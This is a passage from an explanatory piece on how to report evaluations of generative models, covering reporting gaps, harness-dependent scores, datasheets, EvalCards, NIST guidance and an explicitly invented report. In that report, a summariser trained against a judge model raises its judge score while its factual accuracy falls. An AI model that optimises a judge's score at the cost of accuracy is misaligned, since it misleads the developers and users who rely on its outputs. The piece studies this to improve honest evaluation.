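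These scores are most useful for finding responses that contain little about their source, such as a review that would fit any paper. A developer who wants to know whether the shared content is true still needs someone to check a sample against the source.

### Waiting for the outcome

When reviewers call a research idea promising, they are making a prediction that can be tested by waiting for the results. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested what happened when people carried out the ideas.

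The researchers recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each one an idea written by either a person or a language model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and described the results in a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

Scores for the AI-written ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human-written ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's original lead shrank, and on many measures it reversed. A company that chose between the two sources using only the first round of reviews could easily have chosen the wrong one.

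With only 43 projects, the shrinking lead is better established than the reversal. The final scores are still opinions, and they depend partly on how well each expert carried out the project. Random assignment makes that fair on average, but an unlucky or careless experiment can give a good idea a low score. The method is also slow. The projects took more than 4,300 hours of expert work, and by the time they were finished, a developer may have replaced the model that wrote the ideas.

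Outside such experiments, people mostly pursue the ideas they rated highest, which makes the outcomes hard to interpret. Nobody learns how the rejected ideas would have turned out. The chosen ideas also tend to disappoint even if the ratings are unbiased, just as the highest-scoring of 100 outputs tends to be worse than its score. An organisation that wants to know how good its ratings are has to carry out a few ideas chosen at random, including some it rated poorly.

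Those outcomes can then replace the expert labels in the prediction-powered estimate, with the reviewers' first ratings serving as the judge's scores. If 30% of ideas succeed, the outcomes of 40 randomly chosen projects alone would give a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Adding the ratings reduces that error only to the extent that they predict success. Si and colleagues' result is also a reason to correct the ratings of AI-written and human-written ideas separately. Reviewers overrated the AI's ideas by more, so subtracting the same amount from both groups would leave the AI's ideas rated too high relative to the human ones.

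## What a report of a generative-model experiment should contain

Readers can't judge whether to trust a corrected pass rate without knowing how many outputs the experts graded and how the evaluator chose them. Published papers often leave out such details. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025, checking each for 20 details that help others understand or repeat a human evaluation. The median paper gave 7, only five papers gave more than 13, and none gave all 20. Some details don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to give 15 or 16.

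| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that the judges rated | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Guidelines for the judges | 52% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Method for resolving disagreements | 31% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
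| Power calculation | 0% |

These figures overstate how fully papers reported each detail, because any mention counted. Among papers that gave the number of judges, the median was three. About half the papers also used judge models. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when researchers used human judgements to validate a judge model, although mistakes in those judgements can affect how people interpret all the model's later scores.

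Missing details make a study hard to repeat. Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues, of the ReproHum project, listed the obstacles in the title of a 2023 paper, *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*, whose subtitle describes assessing the reproducibility of earlier human evaluations in language research as impossible. The problem now gets more attention. In Dhar and colleagues' review of evaluation methods, reproducibility was a concern in 15% of the papers from 2022 to 2024, up from 1.7% of earlier ones. They also note that software bugs can persist even when a result reproduces, so a successful repeat doesn't prove that the original was right.

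### Same test, different score

Automatic scores are easier to repeat than human judgements, but only if the report describes how the evaluator produced them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of evaluation results in a common format. It includes scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that sends questions to a model and marks its answers.

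Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 published benchmarks on three models and compared the scores answer by answer. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and randomness in how models choose their words could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, the published answers from a Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third test, the rerun used the same procedure but selected different examples because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A reader with only the average scores could not have found these causes.

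### The record, item by item

A report should first give the exact versions of the model, the training data and the test items. Without them, readers may credit one model with another's score, a mistake that Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick made easy. The report should also give the dates of the runs, because companies can update a hosted model without changing its name. A list of test item identifiers is safer than instructions for selecting the items.

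The report should next give the full prompts, the harness and the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) and the maximum length. Without these, readers may unknowingly compare scores that come from different procedures. A low length limit, for example, can cut off correct answers and make a model look worse than it is. The report should also give the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random choices and often lets someone with the same software regenerate the same outputs. A different seed might change the conclusion, so it's better to run several and report every score.

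Readers also need to know how many outputs the model made and how the researchers chose the ones they show, because the outputs alone don't reveal this. Suppose a paper shows eight excellent pictures. If the researchers picked them from 160, the model may produce an excellent picture only one time in twenty. If they are the first eight the model made, they are strong evidence that it usually succeeds, since a model with a success rate below about 69% would produce eight successes in a row less than 5% of the time (0.69⁸ is about 0.05).

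Selected examples can still illustrate a particular strength or failure. Researchers can print them beside an uncurated set chosen by a rule they fixed before seeing any outputs.

A report should label each metric by its role (training, selection or report-only), because a rise in an optimised score is weak evidence of better quality. It should also give each metric's exact formula. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues show that, for the same text and the same total error, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if N counts tokens and 8.79 if N counts words. The ratio of the natural logarithms of these values, 1.28, is the average number of tokens per word. Without the formulas, a reader would mistake the gap between the two values for a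 large difference in quality.

For a judge model, the report should give the version and the full prompt, including any reference answer and the order of the outputs. Readers need the version to tell whether two scores came from the same judge, and whether the judge might favour outputs from its own model family. The prompt can reveal a mistake in the criteria, like the rule that penalised agents for reporting a teammate's error. For human judges, the report should give their guidelines, training, background and pay. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, also recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample (*Best Practice*, 2026). It warns that automated grading can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

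Researchers should report how many variants they tried and abandoned, with their scores. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of the winner's lead may be luck. Selective disclosure on leaderboards causes the same problem. The Network recommends recording every change to a prompt or scoring rubric, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Dhar and colleagues' review describes summarising such a history by plotting performance against the development budget. Suppose method A scores 70 after 5 attempts and method B scores 72 after 200. The plot might show that A was always ahead when both had made the same number of attempts.

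Every main result needs a measure of uncertainty. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the intervals overlap.

Whether two models' intervals overlap is only a rough guide to whether the models differ. If the report includes each model's answers, a reader can run a sharper test by comparing them question by question. In the most favourable case for the second model, it correctly answered every question the first did and four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Even this case is therefore weak evidence that the second model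 is better.

That calculation requires raw outputs and individual judgements, which are the last items in the record. They also let others find empty answers, correct mistaken labels and apply a better metric later. The file should replace each human judge's name with a code, so that an analyst can group judgements by the same person without identifying anyone.

### Forms, cards and databases

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form for describing one experiment in which people typically judge the outputs of comparable systems. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the datasheet's questions, including how the researchers selected the outputs, the sample's statistical power, what the judges saw and how much control they had over their pace. Researchers can answer most of the questions before the study begins and publish a dated copy, so that readers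 can later check whether the plan changed after the results came in. Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 of the datasheet in 2025. Mei and colleagues mention both versions among the documentation methods that researchers have adopted but that have not fully solved the problem of missing information.

Many researchers also have to complete a conference's checklist when they submit a paper. Dhar and colleagues compared two major checklists with the 22 recurring concerns in their review. The checklist for ACL, a language-research organisation, addressed eight of these concerns, and the one for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, addressed six. Both have items on the instructions and pay given to human participants, but neither has an item on metrics that favour particular models or on whether a better score leads to better results in practice.

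*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results for people choosing a model. A card lists the input and output types and the languages that the developer tested. For each benchmark, it gives the metric, the score and whether the prompt included worked examples or other help. It also has space for safety tests, outside risk assessments and footnotes.

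The researchers filled in cards for three models using public documents, and many fields stayed blank. The card for Gemini Flash 2.0 lists 13 benchmark scores but no metric for any of them. Neither this card nor the one for Qwen3-4B-Base has any safety scores. The researchers call the format preliminary and say its usefulness still needs testing. The format has no dedicated field for uncertainty, how outputs were selected or the role of a metric, so a developer would have to put these in the footnotes.

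*Every Eval Ever* is more detailed, and its records are machine-readable. Each record states who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, the sampling settings, and whether a lower score is better. An optional file holds the individual prompts and outputs. In May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors convert many results from existing leaderboards, papers and logs, so the collection's size doesn't show that evaluators have adopted the format.

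The converted records are often incomplete. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records included a temperature. In 98% of all records, the service or platform that ran the model was unknown. The collection accepts such records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. It only partly supports human preference judgements so far, and a study of human ratings would still need something like the datasheet.

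Official guidance is newer, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) releasing a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. It has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 language models to illustrate a method that, NIST reports, often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

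The Network's guide builds on AI 800-2 but does not cover how to interpret results. A third NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), has templates for describing models and datasets to the public. It excludes complete AI systems, such as a chatbot with its safety filters, because methods for documenting those are less mature. NIST plans to submit the final version as a proposal for an international standard, but its use would still be voluntary.

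### An invented report

The following report is entirely invented. In it, a developer has fine-tuned a model to summarise council meeting minutes, using a judge model's score as the reward.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Marlow-7B, version of 3 June 2026, before and after 6,000 steps of training |
| Documents | 9,000 for training, 300 for choosing a version and 400 for the final test, split at random |
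| Outputs | One summary per test document from each model; temperature 0.7, sampling seed 11, limit of 400 words; full prompt attached |
| Examples printed | Three that the developer chose, and the first 20 in a random order fixed before the test |
| Judge model | Tern-2, version of 1 May 2026, which scored each summary alone from 1 to 10; full prompt attached |
| Variants | 24 training runs, including 9 that the developer stopped early; all scores attached |
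| Fact-checking | Two trained checkers per summary, who did not know which model wrote it; a third settled disagreements; kappa 0.68 |
| Reader preference | 40 readers, each of whom compared 10 different pairs without knowing which model wrote which summary |
| Attached data | All 800 test summaries and every individual judgement |
| Limitations | One training seed for the final settings; minutes from a single council |

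| Metric | Role | Before | After | Change or estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | Training and selection | 6.8 | 8.1 | +1.3 (1.2 to 1.4) |
| Summaries with no unsupported claims | Report-only | 87% | 79% | −8 points (−12 to −4) |
| Readers who preferred the new summary | Report-only | – | – | 53% (47% to 59%) |
| Average length in words | Report-only | 142 | 231 | +89 |

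A developer who looked only at the first row of results could write that training "improved summary quality by 19%". The arithmetic is correct, since 1.3 is 19% of 6.8, but the number describes the judge's score. An honest claim would read:

> Training the model against Tern-2 raised the average score Tern-2 gave it from 6.8 to 8.1 on 400 new documents. The share of summaries with no unsupported claims fell from 87% to 79%, and readers showed no clear preference. These results do not show that the new model writes better summaries. Users who need accurate summaries should keep the original model.

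Testing on new documents keeps luck in choosing the final version from inflating the 8.1, but the judge may still be biased.

The fall in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. In the attached judgements, 52 documents had an error-free summary only before training and 20 had one only after. The interval of about four points either way comes from these counts. A reader who had only the two percentages would have to treat the summaries as separate samples, and would get an interval of about five points either way.

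The preference result is less conclusive because the study could easily have missed a preference smaller than about 58%. It had an 80% chance of detecting one of that size, after allowing for repeated judgements by the same readers with an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.05.

The recorded lengths suggest why more of the new summaries contain errors. The new summaries are 1.63 times as long as the old ones. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate per word as before, the share of error-free summaries would have fallen from 87% to 0.87^1.63, or about 80%. The measured share was 79%, so the new model may make about as many errors per word as the old one and just write more words. The developer could test this by training again with a shorter length limit. For now, a new summary is still more likely than an old one to contain an unsupported claim, so the advice to users doesn't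 change.

### Objections to full records

Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers seldom check whether a checklist is accurate or complete, and their own paper shows how easily mistakes can slip through. In a paragraph meant to show that good reporting can be brief, they report that their annotators agreed on 73% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The difference doesn't affect their main findings.

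A detailed record at least makes such errors possible to find. A reviewer could recompute one headline number from the attached judgements, which takes far less time than repeating the experiment. The check wouldn't reveal whether a researcher had left failed variants out of the file. A plan published in advance would help, but only for the variants it listed.

Amironesei and Dunietz list staff time and slower releases among the possible drawbacks of documentation, but note that good records can also speed up later work. Mei and colleagues accept that researchers revising a model quickly may reasonably put speed ahead of documentation. A team could keep brief notes during development and write the full record only for results that it publishes or uses to make a decision.

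Evaluation software can log much of the technical record as it runs, including versions, settings and outputs, and *Every Eval Ever* has programs that convert the logs of three common harnesses. Sharing results can save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The details of human evaluation are harder to record automatically, since someone still has to write down who the judges were and what they had to do.

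Companies may also withhold information for commercial reasons. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model. The announcement did not describe the tasks or how OpenAI had checked them, and it gave no results for other companies' models. Nobody outside the company can verify the improvement. Ganhotra argues that developers should publish an audit trail with every leaderboard score and hold internal tests to the same standard.

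Some secrecy is justified. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous technical information, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators can still publish how they built the test, the number of questions, the settings and the confidence intervals, and share more with trusted outside evaluators. A company has no such reason to withhold the number of variants it tried or the metrics it optimised, because neither reveals a test question or helps anyone misuse the model.
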